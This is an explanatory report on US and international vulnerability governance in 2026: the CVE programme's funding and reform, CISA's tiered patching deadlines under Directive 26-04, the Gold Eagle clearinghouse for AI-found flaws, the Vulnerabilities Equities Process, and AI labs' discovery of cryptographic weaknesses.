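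These metrics have no targets, and O'Flaherty notes that the framework sets no deadlines. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said it was more a basis for a future framework than a full one, and that many of the figures could be measured today but nobody shares them publicly. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and gains customers when the free data are poor, but better public figures would hardly help it win customers, which makes the criticism more credible.

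Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers for commercial software, complained that a large and growing share of new CVE records lack any machine-readable identifier for the affected software, and that he saw nothing in the paper that would change this. In April, NIST stopped promising to add missing identifiers to every record. Unless numbering authorities supply them, scanners like the hospital's will miss more flaws.

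A useful target would be easy to write but harder to enforce. CISA could require, for example, that 95% of new records name the affected product and versions in a form that scanners can read by the end of 2027, and then publish each numbering authority's score. But a numbering authority that found the rules too demanding could leave, and the flaws it handled would then go to an authority of last resort that knows less about them.

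### The attempt to put CVE into law

Two Democratic members of the House, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to give the programme a legal basis through an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. It would have:

- placed the CVE programme under CISA by statute;
- created a 15-member board, with the head of CISA appointing the rotating members but able to remove them only for cause;
- required CISA and NIST to write a ten-year plan for modernising both catalogues;
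- allowed money for the programme to remain available after the end of the financial year;
- authorised contributions from foreign governments.

The last two provisions only partly address the problem of relying on a single sponsor with annual funding. Congress would still have had to approve the money, and other countries could have continued to pay nothing.

CISA was lukewarm. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office helped oversee CVE, said that recognition in law would be helpful but warned that detailed rules would make the programme harder to adapt. Rules on who may sit on the board, for instance, could make it hard to add AI specialists. Cerkovnik has since left the agency, as *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October.

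The amendment never reached a vote. Beardsley wrote that on 29 June 2026 the House Rules Committee included it in the terms for debate, but the House rejected those terms the next day. Government Executive later reported that the committee had not selected the amendment for the floor, so it was apparently left out when the House returned to the bill in July. The House then passed its version of the bill.

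The Senate's draft did not mention CVE. A vote to begin debating the Senate's bill failed by 50 to 46 in July, and debate had still not begun in November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence bill to be settled together with military spending. Negotiators could still add the CVE language to the final text, but its chances look poor because neither chamber's bill contains a version of it.

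### The European database and other alternatives

ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. The NIS2 directive requires ENISA to maintain it, so the database has the explicit legal basis that the NVD lacks. It gives flaws its own numbers but builds on CVE identifiers, and ENISA's Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho has stressed that the database doesn't compete with the CVE system. It could replace some of what the NVD does, but it would lose much of its supply of new entries if the CVE list stopped.

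Others have proposed changing who pays for CVE or who controls it. In April 2025, members of its board announced a private, non-profit CVE Foundation. They argued that a resource used worldwide should not depend on a single government, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025). CISA replied that private organisations face conflicts of interest and might put shareholders ahead of national security. A non-profit has no shareholders, but one that relied on donations from vendors could hesitate to publish records that embarrass them.

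The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a global catalogue that other countries would help to fund and run. This would most directly address the reliance on a single sponsor, but governments would have to agree on how to split the cost, and each has a reason to wait for the others.

Each of these plans has to balance resilience against fragmentation. If Europe, the United States and China each numbered flaws separately, a failure in one system would leave the others running. But the hospital's scanner might report one flaw under three numbers, or miss it because the vendor had used a number that wasn't in the scanner's database. Beardsley, who supports much of the amendment, worries that formal US control of CVE could push other countries toward separate systems and undo 25 years of work on a common one.

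The danger is much smaller for enrichment. Two agencies can each add product lists and scores to the same CVE entry without confusing anyone, as long as each labels what it added. The overlap between NIST and CISA cost $200,000 over about 20 months, which the inspector general counted as waste. But that would be a low price for protection against another lapse if each agency could readily use the other's data. There is thus a good case for a single numbering system with several independent databases built on it.

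ENISA's promotion in December 2026 moves towards that arrangement. ENISA can now recruit and supervise numbering authorities in Europe, which already has about a fifth of all such authorities, and existing European ones can choose to move under its supervision. This spreads the work of running the system, but CISA still funds the shared infrastructure that MITRE operates, so another missed renewal could disrupt European numbering as well.

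## Patching orders and the federal clearinghouse for AI-found flaws

Operators can use the catalogues to learn which flaws exist, but CISA can set repair deadlines only for federal civilian agencies. In June 2026 it shortened the most urgent deadlines, citing AI. In July the White House opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to sort the flaws that AI finds. Neither measure requires vendors to write patches.

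### Whom CISA can order

CISA sets patching deadlines through binding operational directives. *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites federal information security law as the basis for this power. The law requires agencies to comply, but exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," said Chris Butera, CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association.

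A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs therefore has to meet CISA's deadlines, while a private hospital with the same file-transfer program doesn't. CISA can only encourage private hospitals, states and utilities to meet the deadlines.

The directive reaches some private companies through their contracts. Agencies must review their contracts with companies that run systems for them and decide what to change, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. But the directive does not require vendors to repair programs that they merely sell to an agency.

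### Four questions and five outcomes

CISA issued Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. An agency's deadline for each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can untrusted people reach the vulnerable system over a public network such as the internet?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system?

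CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a disclosure centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the result for all 16 combinations:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed to the internet | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
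| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

Any three "yes" answers lead to a three-day deadline, so a flaw in an internal system can be urgent too. A KEV listing alone leads to a 14-day deadline. A flaw that gives total control but gets a "no" on every other question is classed as "fix on system upgrade", so the agency can leave it until the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which may be a long way off.

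CISA deliberately focused on internet-facing systems. The agency reasoned that attackers inside a network mostly use valid passwords and weak settings rather than product flaws, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). It recommends other remedies for those attacks, such as dividing the network into separate parts and using phishing-resistant login methods.

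The forensic check exists because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who has already got in. CISA's guidance suggests that an agency decide within two hours of a KEV listing whether it needs a check. Before installing the patch, the agency should then save evidence from the computer's memory, which disappears when the machine loses power. It should report what happened within 72 hours. Cybersecurity Dive points out that many agencies have small security teams, some of which may not be used to this work.

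CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE entry, so each agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. This makes the directive simple to apply, but a flaw without a CVE identifier has no published answers.

### Sorting two real flaws

Two additions to the KEV catalogue in June 2026 show how the sorting works. Ivanti Sentry is a gateway between employees' phones and an organisation's internal systems, and Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager controls the connections between an organisation's sites. The facts come from ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a newsletter for companies that manage other firms' computers:

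| Question | Ivanti Sentry | Cisco SD-WAN Manager |
|---|---|---|
| In KEV? | Yes, from 11 June | Yes, from 15 June |
| Exposed? | Yes, if outsiders can reach it | Depends on the agency |
| Automatable? | Yes, the attacker needs no login | Apparently not, because the attacker must log in first |
| Total control? | Yes, the attacker can run any command | Apparently not, though the attacker can overwrite files |
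| Deadline | 14 June | 29 June |

An agency whose Sentry gateway was not exposed to the internet would still have had three days to patch it, because the answers to the other three questions are "yes". The Cisco flaw would get 14 days whether or not the system was exposed, provided CISA rated the control it gives an attacker as partial.

The directive scores each flaw separately, but attackers often combine several. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes an attack that used three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product. CISA added two of them to the catalogue on Friday 30 October. The fix for one was due on Monday 2 November, along with a forensic check, and the fix for the other was due on 13 November. Fixing the flaw with the earlier deadline would stop this attack, but perhaps not a different attack that used the other flaw.

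### When the clock starts

The time allowed for a fix starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue or when the agency finds it on one of its systems, whichever happens first. An agency that learns five days after a listing that it runs the product has already missed a three-day deadline. The days are calendar days, so for agencies that had to fix the Ivanti flaw by 2 November, two of the three days fell on a weekend.

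If a flaw isn't in the catalogue, the deadline starts only when the agency itself discovers it. An agency could therefore postpone its deadlines by rarely looking for flaws. The directive limits this by requiring agencies to report their progress automatically through a shared dashboard and to let CISA scan their systems from outside.

Dawson emphasises in *Three days to remediate* that the countdown to the deadline starts whether or not a patch has been released. Dawson's employer sells a version of Linux to federal agencies and benefits from their worry about the deadlines, but the problem is real. The agency has to meet the deadline even though only the vendor can write the patch. If no patch arrives in time, the agency may have to disconnect the system.

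Suppose the Veterans Affairs hospital runs the file-transfer program on a server connected to the internet. Attackers are using an automated exploit that gives them partial control, so the hospital has three days to fix the flaw, but the vendor needs ten days to write a patch. If the hospital takes the server off the internet, the deadline becomes 14 days. The hospital can then install the patch in time, but outside clinics can't send it files for at least ten days. If the exploit gave attackers total control, disconnecting the server would not extend the deadline.

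CISA has been publishing the new deadlines in the KEV catalogue since June, but agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start following the full timetable, so it is too early to judge whether they can keep to it. CISA plans to review the deadlines each year using data, and may shorten them.

### The deadlines it replaced

Directive 26-04 replaced a 2019 directive on serious flaws in internet-facing systems and a 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue and required agencies to fix the flaws in it. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks. CISA sometimes allowed only a day or a week. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who once ran CISA's KEV section, found the reasons for these exceptions "a little mysterious".

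The new rules are stricter for the most dangerous flaws and define them more clearly. They also set deadlines for some flaws before anyone has exploited them. If attackers could automate a flaw's exploitation and use it to take total control of an internet-facing system, the flaw must be patched within three days, even if it isn't in the catalogue.

Shorter deadlines don't guarantee faster repairs. The 2021 directive didn't penalise agencies that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Beardsley doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today. Butera replies that they can, and that CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours for that reason. He also expects agencies to save time on the flaws they are now allowed to postpone.

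### Executive Order 14409

The directive was one of the first results of an order that President Trump had signed eight days earlier. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives instructions to government officials and mostly invitations to everyone else:

| Provision | What officials must do | Effect on companies and other outsiders |
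|---|---|---|
| 2(a) and 2(b) | Give priority to defending national security and military systems | None directly |
| 2(c) | Issue directives to civilian agencies, expand AI-based defences and make security tools easier to obtain | Help for states and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities |
| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Voluntary participation |
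| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI systems that detect vulnerabilities | Possible funding |
| 2(f) | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | New government jobs |
| 3(a) | Create a classified test to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models" | Some developers will have models in this category |
| 3(b) | Design a system for early government access to those models | Voluntary participation |
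| 3(c) | Not treat Section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing of models | Developers need no permit under this section |
| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Enforcement of existing criminal law |

Under the voluntary system, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose together which partners get it early. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, whereas the voluntary system would give officials a say in who learns first about newly discovered flaws. But a developer that prefers to choose alone can decline to take part.

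Section 3(c) only prevents officials from using Section 3 to require a licence for releasing a model. Congress could still pass a law that required one. The government has also used compulsion outside this system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

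The Research Service, which advises Congress, warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers refuse to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. It also notes that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. No provision requires a vendor to repair a flaw, even if a government test found the flaw in its product.

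### The route of a report through Gold Eagle

The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, as the clearinghouse that Section 2(d) had ordered. CISA and the Treasury launched the software for receiving reports in August. Suppose an AI company's model finds a flaw in the file-transfer program and the company decides to report it there:

1. **Intake.** The company submits its report. It could also go straight to the vendor, because Gold Eagle is an additional channel and nobody has to use it.
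2. **Validation.** Gold Eagle helps to check whether the flaw is real and whether somebody else has already reported it. If three companies have scanned the same program, the vendor should receive one report instead of three.
3. **VINCE.** A report that meets the rules for coordinated disclosure opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed with the government. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that VINCE remains CISA's main disclosure tool.
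4. **Ranking.** The clearinghouse is supposed to decide which flaws need attention first. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt said defenders would need to see how the AI models rank severity.
5. **Handover.** Gold Eagle is meant to send validated information quickly to vendors, operators and federal agencies, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

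After the handover, the vendor decides whether and when to write a patch, and the private hospital decides when to install it. If criminals exploit the flaw and CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue, the Veterans Affairs hospital gets a deadline to fix it, but neither the vendor nor the private hospital does.

Removing duplicates and false reports could still help a lot, especially for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Luta Security, which advises on vulnerability disclosure, says AI-generated reports are overwhelming these maintainers. It thinks a clearinghouse could make the reports useful if it filtered them before maintainers saw them and sent fixes to everyone who needed them. Ollmann agrees that duplicate scanning wastes time that analysts could spend on repairs.

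Other critics object to the government's central role. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, argued before the launch that a state-run clearinghouse risks groupthink and regulatory capture. It prefers a decentralised system in which finders and vendors follow shared disclosure standards, and cites Project Glasswing as an example. Glasswing brought capable models to defenders quickly. But separate private programmes can't easily tell whether they are reporting the same flaw to a maintainer, which is the problem Gold Eagle is best suited to solve.

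There seem to be no public figures yet on how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were duplicates or how many led to a patch. The most useful measure would be the time from a validated report to an installed patch, compared with the time for reports sent directly to vendors.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

Gold Eagle rests on the executive order and the agencies' existing powers, not on a dedicated law. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. The first partners included open-source organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the White House didn't name them, though it expected Anthropic to join. The Treasury's prominent role suggests an early focus on banks, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes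 Flight*.

Companies have reason to be cautious about joining. At launch, the administration hadn't said how it would protect sensitive data. In September, lawyers were still listing liability and confidentiality as questions for companies to consider before taking part. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said industry participation could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges.

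A vendor that discloses a flaw might worry that customers will sue or that rivals will learn of it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats. As of July, that protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and in November an industry coalition was still pressing Congress for a ten-year extension. It is hard for companies to make a multi-year commitment to share unpatched flaws if the protection may lapse after a few months.

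Gold Eagle's store of unpatched flaws would also attract attackers, and CISA has not always kept its own systems secure. According to Luta Security, the agency left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts on a public website for six months. The Department of War takes part through the National Security Agency, which is another concern because intelligence agencies sometimes want to keep flaws for their own use.

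### Why faster discovery doesn't speed up repairs

Most organisations were already failing to repair the flaws they knew about. Verizon's 2026 report found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The median probably understates how long repairs take. If only 26% of flaws were fully fixed, the median can't include the rest, because nobody knows when or whether they will be repaired. Verizon's data also predate Mythos Preview, so they don't show how organisations have coped with the flaws AI has found since.

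These numbers depend mainly on how much repair work an organisation can do. An agency that learns of 1,000 flaws a month and has enough staff to fix 400 fixes 40% of them. If AI doubles the number of flaws and the agency hires nobody, it still fixes 400, which is now 20%. Similarly, if organisations' capacity stayed the same while the number of KEV flaws they had to fix rose by 46%, the share they fixed would fall from 38% to 26%. Verizon's figures alone don't show whether this happened.

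Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". Security teams already had more repairs than they could finish, and federal agencies were missing deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalogue, which has over 1,600 entries. Better coordination doesn't provide engineers to write patches, or time when a hospital can safely switch off a system to install them.

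Earlier discovery can still prevent attacks, provided someone repairs the flaws. If a vendor finds and patches a flaw before criminals find it, and operators install the patch, the flaw may never enter the KEV catalogue. Verizon's percentages would not include this success because they cover only flaws that attackers have already used.

Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. This modest benefit matters when staff can repair only a fraction of the flaws.

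### Whether most flaws can wait

CISA is handling the shortage of repair capacity by leaving most flaws for later. Butera said CISA had tested the new rules on the vulnerabilities of an unnamed civilian agency. Only 1% needed repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

In the example, an agency with 1,000 flaws a month would then have ten urgent ones, about 390 others with deadlines and 600 that could wait. Its staff could barely meet every deadline. If AI doubled the number of flaws, about 800 would have deadlines and the staff could fix only half of them. Sorting would still reduce the danger, because the staff could fix all 20 of the most urgent flaws, which they might not manage if they treated every flaw alike.

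The evidence supports Butera's view that most flaws can wait. Attackers are known to have used only about 1.5% of published vulnerabilities, so an agency that hurried to fix every one would waste most of its effort. But Butera's figures come from a single agency, and others may have more internet-facing systems. The KEV catalogue lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos recommends that organisations also use EPSS, which estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days.

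AI could undermine this sorting. A flaw can wait for the next upgrade only if attackers can't reliably automate exploiting it, and AI agents are getting better at every step of an attack. If CISA had to classify every flaw as automatable, the "fix on system upgrade" class would be empty, and even the least urgent flaws would have a 60-day deadline. The agency in the example with 2,000 flaws would then have deadlines for all of them, five times as many as it could fix.

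CISA's reason for giving internal systems less priority could also become outdated. Human attackers inside a network use stolen passwords because this is easier than finding new flaws. For an AI agent, exploiting a product that the agency has put off patching might be just as easy.

CISA has to keep up with these changes after losing nearly a third of its staff in 2025. When it issued the directive, it had an acting director and an acting cybersecurity chief, and Beardsley had already left. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office helped oversee CVE, has since left too. Meanwhile, CISA has taken on Gold Eagle and promised to help agencies that struggle with the new deadlines.

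CISA must also answer three questions about every new CVE entry, and entries have been arriving much faster since April. Software can do some of this work. But if CISA falls behind, as NIST did with its product lists, agencies won't know which deadline applies.

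## Why governments keep some vulnerabilities secret

Governments benefit from some unpatched software, even though they urge others to patch. Intelligence agencies use vulnerabilities to read foreign officials' messages, armed forces use them to disrupt enemy systems, and police use them to get into suspects' phones. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and also helps protect American ones. If it finds a flaw in a hospital's file-transfer program, it can tell the vendor, which helps every customer, or keep the flaw secret and use it against a foreign target that runs the same program.

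### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret; an "equity" is an agency's stake in the flaw. The government created the process in 2010 but revealed it only in 2014, after Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied the report and said the process favoured disclosure. But agencies had not followed the process between 2010 and 2013, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

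The first Trump administration published the current charter in November 2017. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, oversees the process, and the NSA runs its secretariat. The review board is made up entirely of government officials. It includes agencies that use flaws, such as the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and Cyber Command, alongside the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy, State and the Treasury.

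A flaw qualifies for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The process then works as follows:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day. They have five days to say how each choice would affect their work.
3. The members try to agree, and vote if they can't.
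4. An agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are using it.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether operators would install a patch. It weighs this against the flaw's value to intelligence, military or police work and whether other methods would work. It also considers the damage to relations with companies and allies if they learned the government had known about the flaw. Under the charter, the board should disclose the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

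Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and once worked at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge these risks well. Even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices and cash machines contain a piece of vulnerable code.

Agencies don't have to submit a flaw for the board's review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement, though they must report it to the board's chair. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a way into a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, then said it had nothing to submit because it hadn't bought the technical details. Sellers and allies might share less without these exceptions, but the exceptions also let an agency avoid review by buying a flaw instead of finding one.

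### Thirty-nine disclosures

ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report* contains the only official count. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in the 2023 financial year. Of these, 29 were new, and the board had kept the other ten secret in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 the vendors patched, although the law requires ODNI to publish that number.

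Officials have said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that was true of the new flaws in 2023, the board kept at most three of them secret. But that year it also disclosed ten older flaws it had previously kept. At three a year, it would have taken more than three years to accumulate that many, so the board may have kept a larger share in the past. The percentage also leaves out flaws exempt from review and counts every flaw equally, even though one secret flaw in Windows could matter more than 29 disclosed flaws in obscure programs.

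The duty to report to Congress is the only part of the process set in law. A president can change the rest, provided the administration tells the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist, told Zetter Zero Day that the second Trump administration could easily reverse the default and keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

### Britain's panels and China's reporting rule

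The British process resembles the American one but has an outside overseer. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, keeps a flaw secret only if there is a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. A panel of technical experts considers the flaw first, then a board usually chaired by someone from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and finally a committee under the NCSC's chief executive. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the decisions, and this oversight has had a statutory basis since December 2022.

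The NCSC represents the defensive side of the argument, but it is also part of GCHQ. A government committee report cited by SecurityWeek found "unresolved tensions" in this arrangement. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, replied in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that a separate NCSC would see fewer of the flaws that spies find and have less say over them.

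Under China's rule, the state instead learns about flaws that other people have found. Three government bodies published the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September. Vendors must report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Few vendors can write and distribute a patch that quickly, so the state will usually know about a flaw while customers are still exposed.

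China's rule requires companies that provide network products to report vulnerabilities, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). Article 6 only "encourages" others to report, as HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* shows, although American accounts sometimes describe the rule as binding every researcher in China. The difference may matter little in practice, since if a researcher alerts a vendor covered by the rule, the vendor must then report the vulnerability.

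The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft also linked the rule to Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days, and The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that the stockpiling many had feared was probably happening. The timing fits, but those groups could also have become better at finding flaws themselves.

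The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws to governments, possibly before a patch exists, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In 2023 a group of security experts asked the EU to ban agencies from using these reports for spying.

### EternalBlue, and the agencies' reply

The NSA's EternalBlue exploit is the standard example in arguments for disclosure. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing, CVE-2017-0144, and the agency reportedly relied on it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained a set of NSA tools and published EternalBlue in April 2017. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide, including many in British hospitals. In June, NotPetya used it to spread within the networks of companies it had infected. The US government published its charter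 that November, amid what The Washington Times (2017) called growing concern about the hoarding of exploits.

Microsoft had released a patch in March, apparently after a warning from the NSA, so the victims of both attacks had two or three months to protect themselves. If the NSA had told Microsoft when it first found the flaw, the victims would have had years, and many would have replaced the vulnerable computers by then. The case also shows that a secret flaw can become dangerous even if nobody else finds it, because someone can steal it.

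The agencies reply that disclosing flaws can also harm people. Rob Joyce, who in 2017 ran the White House process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, wrote that some let the government watch "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). British officials give preventing terrorism and identifying child abusers as examples of how they use such flaws. Disclosing flaws also doesn't make rivals disclose theirs. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes an Atlantic Council report arguing that the United States must strengthen its supply of exploits to stay competitive with China.

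### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is safer when nobody else is likely to find it. The NSA has long used the phrase "nobody but us" for flaws it thinks only it can exploit. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often others find the same flaw and reached very different answers.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied about 200 zero-days and their exploits, most from a single private source. They estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of such flaws within a year, and that the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other widely used software. They concluded that 15% to 20% of them were found independently by at least two people within a year.

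RAND's figure is probably too low because it leaves out anyone who found a flaw and also kept it secret. The second study's rate may be too high for the subtler flaws that agencies keep, because the study covers popular software that many bounty hunters search at the same time, often with the same tools.

The gap matters more as the years pass. If others find a flaw with the same probability r each year, the chance that somebody has found it after t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t:

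| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance within five years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 25% | 11.8 years |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 56% | 4.3 years |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 67% | 3.1 years |
| 50% (invented, for comparison) | 97% | 1 year |

Suppose a secret flaw is worth $5m a year to an agency and would cause $50m of harm if a hostile group found it. Keeping it for another year makes sense only if the chance of a hostile group finding it in that time is below 10%. If every rediscovery were hostile, keeping the flaw would make sense under the RAND estimate but not under the other study's. Many finders report what they find, so the rate of hostile rediscovery is lower than either figure. But theft adds to the risk, as it did with EternalBlue.

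### What cheap discovery does to the balance

Both estimates date from a time when finding a serious flaw took rare skill. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone undetected for 27 years, which would have made it well suited to being kept secret. But cheaper models have since found some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, many attackers could be able to find a flaw in less than a year that only a frontier model finds cheaply today. Nobody has yet published a rediscovery rate for AI-found flaws that is comparable to the 2017 figures.

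A secret flaw is worth less to an agency when vendors can scan their own code, because a vendor may fix the flaw at any time without knowing the agency relied on it. An agency also loses little by giving up a flaw if it can find a replacement for a few thousand dollars.

One argument against disclosure depends on how common vulnerabilities are. In 2014 the security specialist Dan Geer asked whether they are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each disclosure meaningfully reduces the danger. If they are so dense that attackers can always find another, disclosing one protects hardly anybody, and attackers can study the patch to learn how to attack operators who are slow to install it. AI has found so many flaws that this worry is reasonable. But AI can also find and repair flaws in bulk, which would make them sparser in well-maintained software.

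On balance, AI strengthens the case for disclosing flaws in popular software whose code anyone can scan. The case is weaker for specialised software used almost only by a hostile state's armed forces, since outsiders may not be able to get the code and hospitals don't depend on it.

The VEP board's process also isn't designed for the number of flaws AI can find. Its members discuss and vote on flaws individually, and they disclosed 39 in a year. An agency that used a model like Mythos Preview to search common software could overwhelm the board within weeks, even if most of the findings were minor.

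In a 2026 article, Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cybersecurity for Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, examines the growing tension between offensive and defensive interests. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), AI systems in both the United States and China can now find vulnerabilities, and disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort, with large-scale repair, before adversaries take advantage. Keeping a secret stockpile is hard to reconcile with this effort, because agencies would be helping to organise repairs while withholding some of the flaws.

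### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, no single vendor can patch them. Operators must instead move to newer "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods.

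The US government knew about the discoveries before the public did. Its conversations with the companies began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Google also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them paused. On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

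Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* notes that those attacks affected no system in use, which explains the greater openness.

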